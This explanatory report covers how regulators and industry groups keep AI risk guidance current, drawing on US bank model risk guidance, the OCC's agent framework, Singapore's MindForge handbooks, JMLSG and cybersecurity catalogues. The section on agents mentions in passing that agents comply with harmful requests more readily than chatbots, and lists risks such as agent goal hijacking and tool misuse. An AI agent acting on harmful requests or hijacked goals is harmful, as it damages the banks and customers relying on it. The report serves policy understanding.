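# Keeping AI risk guidance current through standing industry-regulator working groups

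## What are living guidance documents and standing working groups?

Guidance explains how an organisation can meet a legal obligation or manage a risk, and is usually not legally binding. A living guidance document is one that its publisher says it intends to revise regularly. A standing working group is a body with continuing membership that maintains guidance after it is first published, unlike a task force or one-off consultation, which ends on publication. Regulators and companies use living documents and standing groups where a technology changes faster than the law usually does, as artificial intelligence (AI) does now.

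### Laws, rules, standards and guidance

Legislatures write laws, which tend to be general. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, but it doesn't specify what effective oversight would look like in a hospital or a bank. A government agency can add binding rules (called regulations in the United States) under powers the legislature has given it, and can penalise those who break them. Standards bodies write technical standards, which set out methods or measurements that companies may ignore unless a law or contract gives them weight. For the AI Act, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC writes the standards, and most of its members come from industry (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Standards can also leave questions open, as the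 one on accuracy does by offering metrics but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell.

Guidance is looser still. Since 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has issued guidance under a regulation called *Good guidance practices* (2019). Such guidance describes the agency's interpretation of, or policy on, a regulatory issue. It binds neither the public nor the agency, and a company may take another approach if that approach satisfies the law. FDA staff may not write "shall" or "must" in guidance, except to describe an existing legal requirement.

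Few companies ignore guidance, although on that description they safely could. FDA employees may depart from it only with a justification and a supervisor's agreement, so a company that follows it has an easier time with the agency than one that does not. Erika Lietzan (2020), a public member of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, told the Conference in a comment that FDA staff take the restriction seriously. The Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo studied the question more widely for the same body in 2016 and 2017, interviewing 135 people across eight areas of regulation, including officials, industry lawyers and staff of non-governmental organisations. Critics had long complained that guidance binds in practice, and Parrillo reported on the blog Notice & Comment that the complaint often has a genuine basis. Interviews cannot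 show how often this happens, but the finding does not rest on industry accounts alone.

Bank supervision has the same tension. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, adopted a rule reaffirming that supervisory guidance lacks the force of law, but it still uses guidance to tell banks what supervisors expect (OCC, 2021). An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, notes that the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, classed an earlier piece of bank guidance as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That statute concerns which texts agencies must submit to Congress, so the finding did not make the guidance enforceable. The article adds that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and monitors its AI, however the text is classified.

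Courts also use guidance. In the United Kingdom, a court deciding whether a bank employee committed an offence by failing to report suspected money laundering must take account of industry guidance that a Treasury minister has approved. American negligence law gives industry practice some weight but does not treat it as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radio receivers, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. By the same logic, a company that followed its industry's guidance on AI would have evidence of reasonable care but could still lose a negligence suit.

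Voluntary guidance can also gain force through contracts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) advises insurers to consider which standards a customer has been audited against, and governments to recognise effective private standards in guidance or procurement. If insurers follow this advice, a voluntary standard could affect what a company pays for cover, or whether it can get any.

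### Who writes the text

The FDA writes its own guidance and takes comments from outsiders, but it decides what the guidance says. For guidance that breaks new ground or deals with complex or controversial matters, the agency publishes a draft, announces it in the Federal Register (the US government's official journal), invites comments, and then issues a final version with whatever changes it considers appropriate. When prior participation is not feasible, it can skip the draft and take comments afterwards. Anyone may ask at any time for existing guidance to be revised or withdrawn. Companies may also submit their own drafts, which the FDA welcomes as a way to understand the issues better, according to its *Background* page on these practices.

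Regulators and companies can also write guidance together. The EU came close to this with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text on how model developers can comply with the AI Act. Lawmakers added the provisions on general-purpose AI late in the negotiations, and the formal standards process was too slow for the deadline, so they called for a code instead. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, more than a thousand people and organisations took part over nine months, independent experts chaired the process, and the code came out in July 2025. The Act gives model developers a leading role in the drafting, with everyone else supporting them.

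In the remaining arrangement, industry writes the guidance and an authority approves it. The UK's Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG) brings together trade bodies from the financial sector and publishes guidance on their members' duties under the money-laundering laws. According to JMLSG's *What we do* page, a private body cannot issue legally binding text, and the guidance gets its significance from Treasury approval. JMLSG uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for one way of meeting a requirement when others are allowed. A firm that departs from the guidance should document its reasons and may have to justify them to the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA also publishes a guide to financial crime, but of the two, only the JMLSG text has the legal status of "relevant guidance".

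Any of these arrangements can produce either a living document or a text that goes unrevised for a decade. The FDA commits to reviewing its guidance periodically but sets no interval, so its ordinary guidance can be revised but is not living in the strict sense. A clearer example is the framework for bank examiners in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which the agency issued on 4 November as a living document. The title has been the US government's official term for AI since September 2026.

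A regulator can also maintain a living document alone, without a standing working group. A standing group has members who stay on to maintain a text, as JMLSG's do. The law firm A&O Shearman's *JMLSG publishes revisions to Part 1 of AML/CFT guidance* (2026) describes how JMLSG consulted in June 2026 on changes that followed new money-laundering regulations and published the revised text by early September. The thousand participants in the EU code, by contrast, took part in a nine-month drafting exercise.

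### The problem of speed and knowledge

Detailed laws about new machines have often failed to last. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns against writing technology-specific law for AI, using the example of American elevator statutes from the early twentieth century. These statutes regulated rope strength and brake mechanisms, and in many states they barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that ran faster than 200 feet per minute, a little over two miles per hour.

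Softer instruments, such as guidance and technical standards, can also lag. US bank regulators issued their main guidance on model risk management (how banks test, approve and monitor the quantitative models they rely on) in April 2011. They supplemented it but did not replace it until April 2026. The replacement, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The European Commission requested the AI Act's technical standards in May 2023 and, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, they were not due until the last quarter of 2026. That delay was a key reason lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

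Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. If that rate held, the length would grow almost fivefold in the nine months it took to write the EU code.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait may leave society exposed. In principle, a living document is one way out of this dilemma, because its publisher can issue guidance based on thin evidence and correct it later. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, similarly finds that regulators could shape company practice, but only if regulation can evolve alongside the technology.

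Regulators often do not know what guidance to write, which makes speed matter more. The EU's national authorities have "limited to no technical expertise" in assessing AI, depending on the country, according to *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026), a paper on regulatory sandboxes (schemes in which companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision). In April 2025, the US Government Accountability Office reported a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise.

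Hiring would close only part of the gap. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, an agency can buy technical skill, but knowledge of how a technology behaves in use and how firms weigh its trade-offs stays inside the firms. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes another problem, with systems that developers use only in-house. Regulators need to know a system's capabilities and uses to establish jurisdiction over it, but they cannot compel that information until they have done so.

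The people who know most about a technology usually work for, or are paid by, the firms that gain most from lenient text. This is a reason both to include companies in the drafting and to worry about their influence on it. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that dominant technology companies often promote their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that smaller competitors will struggle to comply. Strict text can therefore also benefit incumbents. Economists and lawyers call the general danger regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest.

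The EU code drew a similar complaint before it was finished. Gardhouse and colleagues report concerns that several leading US developers had privileged access and disproportionate influence over the final text. Oueslati co-wrote the article they cite for this, so it is better read as an informed accusation than as an independent finding.

*Law Proofing the Future* would avoid the problem by leaving most new technology to the general principles of the common law, which no single industry drafts. This argument has some merit, and the elevator statutes are a fair warning of the problem. But courts mostly rule after harm has happened, and a hospital needs an answer when it is deciding whether to switch a system on.

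### Why AI agents strain existing guidance

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, with limited human direction at each step. Much existing guidance assumes that a person checks what the system predicts or drafts, but with an agent, people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots, so developers must design the prompts, tools and surroundings safely, as well as the model. Technical sophistication is a poor guide to the danger. The OCC (2026) gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

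Agents also change when their developers update the underlying model. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, where it lost money and repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. Results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially with newer models and better oversight tools, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it also gave away a games console. Testing the first version would have told an assessor little about the later one, and good results in one office did not carry over to another.

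### Four points of comparison

Arrangements for keeping guidance current differ in how often the guidance is revised, how versions are handled, who participates and how dissent is treated. The revision interval is the time between versions of a document. The drafting lag is the time between the evidence a version rests on and the version's publication, so a group could publish every year and still be working from old evidence. Readers need to know which version applies, so the FDA must date each guidance document and name any earlier one that it replaces.

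Participation covers who may take part and on what terms. Anyone can comment on FDA guidance, while financial firms are represented at JMLSG through trade bodies. Dissent covers what happens to objections that the drafters reject. The public can generally inspect comments sent to the FDA, so rejected objections stay on record. If a group meets in private and publishes only the agreed text, there may be no record of them.

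## How do bank regulators and banks keep AI guidance current?

Bank regulators already had guidance on automated decisions when generative AI arrived, because banks had long used mathematical models to score borrowers and estimate losses. Countries update their guidance in different ways. US regulators write their own text and replace it when they see fit. In Singapore, a consortium of financial firms writes handbooks to go with the regulator's guidelines. British trade bodies write the guidance on money laundering and submit it to the Treasury for approval.

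### Fifteen years with one American text

The OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, jointly wrote the model risk guidance of April 2011. Bankers generally call it SR 11-7, the Fed's number for its version (SR stands for "Supervision and Regulation"). The third federal bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance with technical changes in June 2017, so all three agencies shared the text for only the last nine of its fifteen years.

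Meanwhile, the agencies kept the guidance up to date by supplementing it with other documents. According to the OCC, these included a booklet in its handbook for examiners and a 2021 statement on the models banks use to detect money laundering. In 2025 the OCC also told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year, which suggests some people had been reading it that way. A 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models stayed in force throughout.

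Adding to the guidance took less work than rewriting it, but banks had to piece together the current position from texts of different ages. In April 2026 the OCC rescinded four of these texts at once, including a 1997 bulletin.

### The April 2026 replacement

The three agencies issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026, as SR 26-2 at the Fed and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. In the cover letter to the Fed's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), its director of supervision, Randall Guynn, attributed the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and to advances in modelling.

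The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without using such theories. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can matter to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models.

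To decide how much attention a model needs, a bank first assesses the model's inherent risk, which grows with its complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and the flaws in its data. The bank also considers exposure, meaning how much its decisions depend on the model's output, and purpose, since a model matters more if it helps to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. Exposure and purpose together determine what the agencies call materiality. A simple model behind a large mortgage portfolio can therefore deserve closer scrutiny than a complex one that affects few decisions. For models it considers immaterial, a bank may do little more than identify them, monitor their performance and watch for changes that would make them material.

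A material model gets much fuller treatment. Its developers begin with a clear statement of purpose and test it on data they did not use to build it, including data from other periods. Validation normally comes before first use and includes checking the model's design and comparing its outputs with what happened. If an urgent business need forces the bank to use the model sooner, it should tell the people relying on it about the limitations and consider restricting its use. The bank continues to monitor the model afterwards and may need to adjust or rebuild it if it stops performing as expected. The agencies also look for "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who have the knowledge, independence and standing to get a model changed. The same principles apply to a model bought from a vendor, even though the bank may never see the code or the data.

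In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance and leave each bank to work out suitable controls through its own risk management and governance. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI models.

The exclusion left the banks with the newest systems with the least specific advice, but it has some practical logic. The validation method works best when a model's estimate can later be checked against what happened, such as whether a borrower repaid or defaulted. An agent that handles a customer's complaint produces a chain of actions, may respond differently to the same request on another day, and may change when its vendor updates the underlying model. The right answer is much harder to determine in that case.

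The guidance's definition of a model also excludes software that follows fixed rules. The simple payment agent that the OCC later cited as an example of a risky but unsophisticated system would therefore probably have fallen outside the guidance even if the agencies had not excluded agentic AI.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

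The agencies set no date for reviewing the new text. Banks can send feedback through the Fed's website, and the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". This public call for facts and opinions would cover banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, almost twelve weeks later, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. Even after a prompt request, the agencies would have had to read the answers and draft a text.

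### Examiners went ahead of the guidance

Supervisors began looking at AI agents before there was guidance on them. In May 2026 the OCC warned in its twice-yearly risk report that AI was making fraud easier and cyberattacks on banks faster and more sophisticated. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took the report as a sign that guidance was coming. By 12 June, regulators had begun asking banks during routine examinations about their use of AI, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

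State regulators published before the OCC did. American banks can hold a national charter, which puts them under the OCC, or a state charter, and state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the state regulators' umbrella group had set out the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

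There is a good case for questioning banks about AI before writing guidance. Examiners who spend months asking about AI learn more about how banks use it, and whoever drafts the guidance can draw on that knowledge. However, the banks had to answer questions before they could read how examiners would weigh the answers. National and state-chartered banks now also have separate examination guides, and neither authority controls when the other revises its guide.

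### The OCC's framework for agents

On 4 November 2026, six and a half months after the agencies left agents out of their April guidance, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its own examiners that deals mainly with generative and agentic AI. The April guidance still covers other AI models. James Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed both the new bulletin and the April one.

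The OCC sorts sixteen components into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the international law firm Morrison Foerster, gives enough detail to apply the pillars to a particular system. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent read and pay suppliers' invoices.

Purpose concerns what the bank allows the agent to do. The bank may write down which tasks the agent is and isn't for, who can start it, which systems and data it can reach, and when a person must review its work or suspend the agent. It may do this before the agent goes live and again after any material change. Risk concerns what would happen if the agent made a mistake, such as paying a fraudster who had sent a convincing invoice.

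Control covers the measures that could prevent such an error, and the most important choice is the role of people. With a human in the loop, an employee approves each payment before it leaves. With a human on the loop, the agent pays on its own while an employee monitors it and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The better choice for the bank depends on the size of the possible harm, whether the bank can reverse a payment, and how many payments there are. An employee who must approve thousands of invoices a day may not read any of them properly, so high volume is a reason to consider how good the review is as well as whether it happens.

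The same pillar covers security and data controls. Examiners may treat the agent's permissions as part of the bank's attack surface, the set of points through which an attacker could get in. An attacker could do more through an agent that can read incoming email and send money than through one that can only read email. The bank may also have to govern the data the agent creates, including prompts, outputs and logs.

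On oversight, the examiner considers who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it. The bank may keep an inventory of its AI systems and name an executive responsible for each important use. Its monitoring may need to detect rare events as well as track average performance, since an agent that pays 99.9% of invoices correctly could still get the largest payment of the year wrong.

Resilience is about what happens after a failure. For more autonomous or consequential systems, a bank may test whether it can detect the problem, contain it, switch the agent off and keep paying its suppliers by other means. The OCC also includes outside agents that reach the bank through its ordinary channels, such as a customer's shopping assistant. Assurance, the last pillar, calls for evidence that the controls work, from testing, records, internal audit and checks on vendors.

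The framework also shows examiners how a bank might sort its uses of AI into risk tiers. The factors include the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers, the sensitivity of the data, how well anyone can explain the output, and the extent of the system's permissions. The OCC puts most weight on the potential consequences, the degree of human oversight, and what it calls transfer of agency, meaning how far the bank has handed the decision to the machine. The invoice agent would rank low if it could only prepare payments for an employee to approve, and higher if it could wire large sums abroad by itself, even if both versions used the same model. The OCC describes both its method and its tier definitions as illustrative, so banks can use their own.

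Part of the November text brings back by analogy what the agencies excluded in April. The OCC considers that certain model risk principles may still be useful for agents, provided that the bank adapts the frequency and independence of its checks to systems that change quickly, give variable answers or depend on a vendor's continual updates. Those features make an agent hard to validate in the ordinary way, which helps explain the April footnote.

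According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess their AI use or risk management against the framework, and it says it does not intend to create new expectations. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category, and a bank need not set a separate risk appetite (a statement of how much risk the board will accept) for AI, though its board may choose to.

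Large banks will very likely read the document. Morrison Foerster tells clients that it offers insight into what examiners may consider, and banks have an obvious reason to prepare for that. The wording will also encourage them to prepare, because many passages describe what "a bank may" do. The disclaimer gives a bank grounds to object if an examiner treats an illustration as a requirement, but few banks are likely to want that argument.

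The OCC discloses in a footnote that it prepared the framework with the assistance of AI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. The agency presents this as a way to set an example for the banks it supervises, in line with a presidential order promoting AI. The footnote doesn't identify the AI system or the passages it helped with. If AI shortens drafting, an agency could revise its guidance more often, although the time people take to review and approve the text would then limit how often. It is somewhat awkward for an examiner to ask a bank to document its use of AI when the examiner's own guide includes so little detail about how AI was used to prepare it.

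The OCC intends to revise this document regularly as the technology, banks' uses of it and supervisors' understanding change. Newsroom America lists stakeholder feedback as another reason for revisions. The OCC gives no interval and names no standing group to do the work, so it alone decides when the technology has changed enough to justify a new version. The first version is a month old, so it is too early to tell whether the OCC will revise it regularly.

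### Singapore's Project MindForge

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has worked with companies on AI guidance for longer. It has repeatedly issued general guidance and then run a joint project to make it usable. *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*, by the London-based law firm Linklaters, begins its account in 2018, when MAS issued fourteen principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in financial firms' use of AI. The principles were too general to tell a bank how to test a lending model for unfairness, so MAS set up the Veritas Initiative, in which financial institutions, consultancies and technology companies turned them into a method and a software toolkit between 2020 and 2023.

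MAS announced Project MindForge in June 2023 to extend Veritas to generative AI. According to *MAS Project MindForge*, by the Singapore law firm Rajah & Tann, the project was to examine the technology's risks and opportunities for finance, develop a framework for its responsible use, and help firms apply it to problems they share.

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS partners industry to develop generative AI risk framework for financial sector* (2023) records that MAS announced the conclusion of phase one on 15 November 2023, less than five months after announcing the project, and released a summary of the risk framework. The full white paper was due in January 2024, but Linklaters dates its publication to May 2024, about six months after the summary.

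In phase two the members widened the scope from generative AI to traditional, generative and agentic AI, and brought in insurers and capital markets firms alongside the banks. They wrote three handbooks. The *Executive Handbook*, released in November 2025, is for senior managers. The *Operationalisation Handbook* explains in detail how to carry out each practice, and a companion volume contains case studies from individual firms. MAS published the last two on 20 March 2026 as the core of an AI risk management toolkit, 22 months after the white paper from phase one.

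Published accounts differ on the size of the consortium. In the MAS announcement, reprinted in FF News' *MAS Partners Industry to Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), the 24 members include banks, insurers, capital market firms and other industry partners. Fintech News Singapore describes 24 financial institutions working alongside other partners, while Human Resources Online's *MAS unveils AI Risk Management Toolkit for Singapore's financial services sector* gives the number of members as 34, not including MAS. The smaller figure most likely leaves out the technology firms, consultancies and industry associations. The difference matters for working out who influenced the text, because a consultancy that sells AI governance services has an interest in what the guidance recommends.

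The *Executive Handbook* has seventeen considerations. The first ones cover the responsibilities of the board and senior management, and the policies that define what counts as AI within the firm. The firm should then keep an inventory of its AI uses and assess how serious the risk is in each. The next considerations follow a single use of AI from design and data, through testing, to monitoring in operation. Firms should prepare monitoring and contingency plans before deployment, then record and review later changes. The last considerations cover staff skills and technical support. A firm should scale these measures to the nature of its business and the extent of its AI use.

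Much of this resembles the OCC's framework, including the inventory and the new review after a change, but in Singapore the member firms supply the examples of good practice. The companion volume also records their experiences and the lessons they learned. A handbook based on what members already do is likely to be practical, but following it may involve little that they aren't already doing.

MAS kept responsibility for writing the guidelines. Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore's MAS Rolls Out AI Risk Toolkit* reports that MAS put its proposed guidelines on AI risk management out to consultation in November 2025. In Singapore, guidelines of this kind are not legally binding, although MAS can consider how well a firm observes them when it assesses the firm's risk. The consortium's handbook shows firms how to meet MAS's expectations, and its four sections follow the structure of the proposal: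 scope and oversight, AI risk management, management of the AI lifecycle, and "enablers" such as skills and resources.

The handbook came out on 20 March 2026, while MAS was still reviewing responses to its consultation on the guidelines, according to MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026). Firms got practical advice sooner than if the consortium had waited, but any significant change to the guidelines would make parts of the handbook inconsistent with them. MAS allowed for this by promising to update the handbook periodically, as the industry's use of AI matures and to reflect its own supervisory expectations.

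In the same announcement, MAS said it would continue the work by setting up an AI risk management workgroup under BuildFin.ai, a programme for collaboration on AI in finance. The workgroup will consist of firms from the MindForge consortium and other industry practitioners. They will develop resources to help firms apply the guidance, share knowledge, and build frameworks for the risks of newer technologies such as agentic AI. FF News considers these frameworks the main development to watch.

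MindForge ran in phases, and MAS announced the end of each, so its members had no obligation to maintain what they had written. The workgroup, with continuing members, could also do that maintenance. MAS's announcement set no deadline for the workgroup's first text on agents and no interval for later ones, and it did not mention members from outside the industry. Without a set interval, updates to the handbook will depend on firms' willingness to keep lending staff.

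### Three other approaches

In the United States, a group of regulators and financial companies also produced a joint text, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the Treasury released in February 2026. It adapts to finance the general AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It can therefore go out of date when banks start to use AI differently or when NIST revises the general framework.

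Britain's FCA published its expectations for companies that want to develop or deploy AI agents in financial services on a web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on 23 November. The intended readers include technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA modified the page the following morning. The change may have been as small as a corrected link, but it shows the appeal of a web page, which a regulator can revise in minutes without assembling a committee. The danger is that a firm designs its controls around one version and does not notice when the wording changes.

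The Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 economies coordinate, produced sound practices on AI in 2026. Its members are public authorities, so banks can send comments but have no seat. Its texts do not bind its members, so a national regulator has to work the practices into its own guidance, which adds a second drafting delay.

### A longer record in money laundering guidance

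None of the AI arrangements has lasted long enough to show whether a joint group will keep revising its text after the initial enthusiasm fades. But the trade bodies in Britain's Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG) have produced guidance for the financial sector since 1990, at first with the Bank of England, and they revised it again this year.

| Guidance | Who drafts it | What prompts a revision | Dates |
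|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance | Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC | No stated trigger; in 2026 the agencies cited supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling | April 2011; replaced April 2026 |
| OCC framework for examiners | OCC, with help from AI | Changes in technology, uses and supervisors' understanding; feedback | November 2026 |
| MindForge handbooks | Consortium of firms, led by MAS | Maturing use of AI; MAS's expectations | November 2025 and March 2026, after a white paper in May 2024 |
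| FCA page on agents | FCA | The FCA's own decision | 23 November 2026; modified the next day |
| JMLSG guidance | Financial trade bodies, with Treasury approval | Mainly changes in money-laundering law | Since 1990; latest revision September 2026 |

JMLSG differs from the AI groups in two ways. Treasury approval gives its guidance legal weight, so firms have a strong reason to pay for its upkeep. Approval also means that somebody outside the industry has to accept the text. MAS led the MindForge project and, as Rajah & Tann notes, hosts the handbook on its website, but it described no comparable formal approval step when it announced the toolkit.

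The other difference may matter more for AI. When Parliament or the Treasury changes the money-laundering regulations, JMLSG receives a published text and an effective date. Its members may disagree about what the new rule requires, but they can hardly dispute that the guidance needs revising. Changes in AI seldom come with such clear notice. Each time a vendor updates a model or a bank gives an agent access to one more system, the guidance becomes a little less accurate, but no single change makes a revision unavoidable.

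The MindForge handbook will have one trigger like the JMLSG's when MAS settles its guidelines. Otherwise, MAS and the OCC rely on conditions such as the technology maturing or supervisors understanding it better, and somebody has to decide when those conditions have been met. Regulators could instead tie reviews to dated events, such as a serious failure of an AI agent at a bank or the release of a major new model. A fixed annual review would be cruder, but it would require the drafters to explain any decision to leave the text unchanged.

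## How do cybersecurity bodies keep their guidance current?

Bank regulators revise their guidance when they judge that enough has changed, which can take years. Cybersecurity bodies vary more in how often they update theirs. NIST, the US standards agency, has published three versions of its Cybersecurity Framework in twelve years, while MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, updates its catalogue of attackers' techniques about every six months. The schedules differ mainly because of what the two documents contain.

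### Three speeds of revision

NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014, a year after President Obama ordered a voluntary set of practices for critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. New versions followed in April 2018 and February 2024. The framework is a list of outcomes, and organisations choose how to reach them. One outcome is that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its authorised users, services and hardware. Version 2.0 groups 106 outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

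The latest revision of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework took two years, from a request for information in February 2022 to the final text. There is good reason to leave the framework unchanged for long periods, because many other documents depend on it. For instance, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), an October 2026 draft for NIST, links the framework's six functions to its advice on reporting technology risk to senior leaders. If NIST rearranged the functions, it would have to revise documents like this one, and companies would have to redo the internal records they have built on the framework. NIST keeps the standards that support each outcome in a separate online list, so it can update the list between versions.

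MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue records techniques that attackers have used. Each entry has a number, a description, examples of the groups or malicious software that used the technique, and advice on detecting and countering it. The entry for phishing, for example, describes several kinds of deceptive message and links to reports of real campaigns. Anyone can write to MITRE to propose a new technique or send evidence about an existing one. Proposers normally have to cite public reports of attackers using the technique in real intrusions, and MITRE's staff decide what goes in. They release the changes together, usually in April and October.

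MITRE also keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It includes realistic demonstrations by security researchers as well as real attacks, so it can list a method before criminals adopt it.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of software security specialists, revises its lists less often than MITRE does but more often than NIST revises its framework. In 2023 its volunteers listed the ten most serious risks for applications built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The next edition, labelled 2025, came out in November 2024 and was still the newest list for language models in September 2026, when OWASP updated its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*. The volunteers released a separate top ten for agents in December 2025, labelled 2026. Its entries include hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools and abusing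 its permissions.

OWASP's top ten lists are harder to extend than MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, because each new entry pushes out an old one and the volunteers have to agree on which risks matter most. Every new edition also makes work for people who rely on the old one. OWASP's crosswalk connects 51 risks from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's and the EU AI Act. Each of those texts changes on its own schedule, and somebody has to recheck the connections when it does.

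### Why a catalogue can change faster than a list of duties

Each entry in ATT&CK is a factual claim that can be checked separately, so MITRE can correct one without reopening the others. For example, if MITRE records that a criminal group stole login tokens, a critic can check the report behind that entry, and the result does not affect the entry for phishing. A new entry does not require anyone to buy anything, although a security team may decide to.

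New security requirements cost somebody money. Card networks enforce the payment card industry's security standard through contracts, so shops and payment processors have to go back to their suppliers and auditors when the standard adds a requirement. Even the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework is compulsory for federal agencies, which President Trump ordered to use it in 2017. The people who must comply will want to argue about whether a requirement is necessary, what it costs and how long they have to meet it, and evidence that an attack happened doesn't settle these questions.

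NIST publishes both kinds of document, so a rough comparison is possible. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems defines terms and classifies attacks and countermeasures. NIST published one edition in January 2024 and another in March 2025. On 9 November 2026, it released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on agents, and invited comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft draws on published research and conversations with specialists. NIST's profile on AI and cybersecurity, which suggests what organisations should do, was already under way in February 2025 but has not yet reached its first formal draft. The taxonomy has progressed faster, as one would expect, though two documents are weak evidence.

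| Document | What it contains | Editions | Time between editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Outcomes that a security programme should achieve | February 2014, April 2018, February 2024 | About four years, then almost six |
| OWASP top ten for language models | The ten risks that volunteers consider most serious | August 2023, November 2024 | About fifteen months |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Definitions and classes of attack on AI | January 2024, March 2025, draft November 2026 | Fourteen months, then about twenty to the draft |
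| MITRE ATT&CK | Techniques that attackers have used, with examples | Usually April and October each year | About six months |

Even a current catalogue can leave a lot out. ATT&CK mostly covers techniques that attackers have already used and somebody has written about, so one that a government uses in secret may be missing for years. A hospital also can't use a catalogue to work out how much protection is enough. One solution is for guidance that changes slowly to cite sources that are updated more often, as NIST does in its AI profile. Beside the outcome on identities and credentials, the profile cites ATLAS, OWASP's top ten for language models and a 2025 threat report from the EU's cybersecurity agency. Those references will go out of date sooner than the outcome, and NIST can replace them without rewriting it.

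### NIST's profile on AI and cybersecurity

A profile adapts the Cybersecurity Framework to one sector or technology. NIST began its profile for AI, IR 8596, with a concept paper in February 2025, followed by a workshop on 3 April and online meetings in the summer. NIST's slides for a later meeting, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), list what it learned at each stage. People who responded to the concept paper agreed that organisations needed guidance and that the framework was the right place to start. The workshop identified the critical topics, and the summer meetings refined the priorities.

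Most of these people belonged to the project's community of interest, which anyone can ask to join through a form on the project's website. By December 2025 more than 6,500 people had joined, according to NIST.

NIST published the preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) on 16 December 2025 and accepted comments for 45 days, until 30 January 2026. Two of the draft's nine authors work for NIST and the other seven for MITRE, which means that MITRE, the organisation behind the fastest of these documents, also helps to write one of the slowest. The draft came before the formal stage of NIST's usual process. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) explains that the agency wanted reactions to the planned direction and content before it wrote what it calls the initial public draft.

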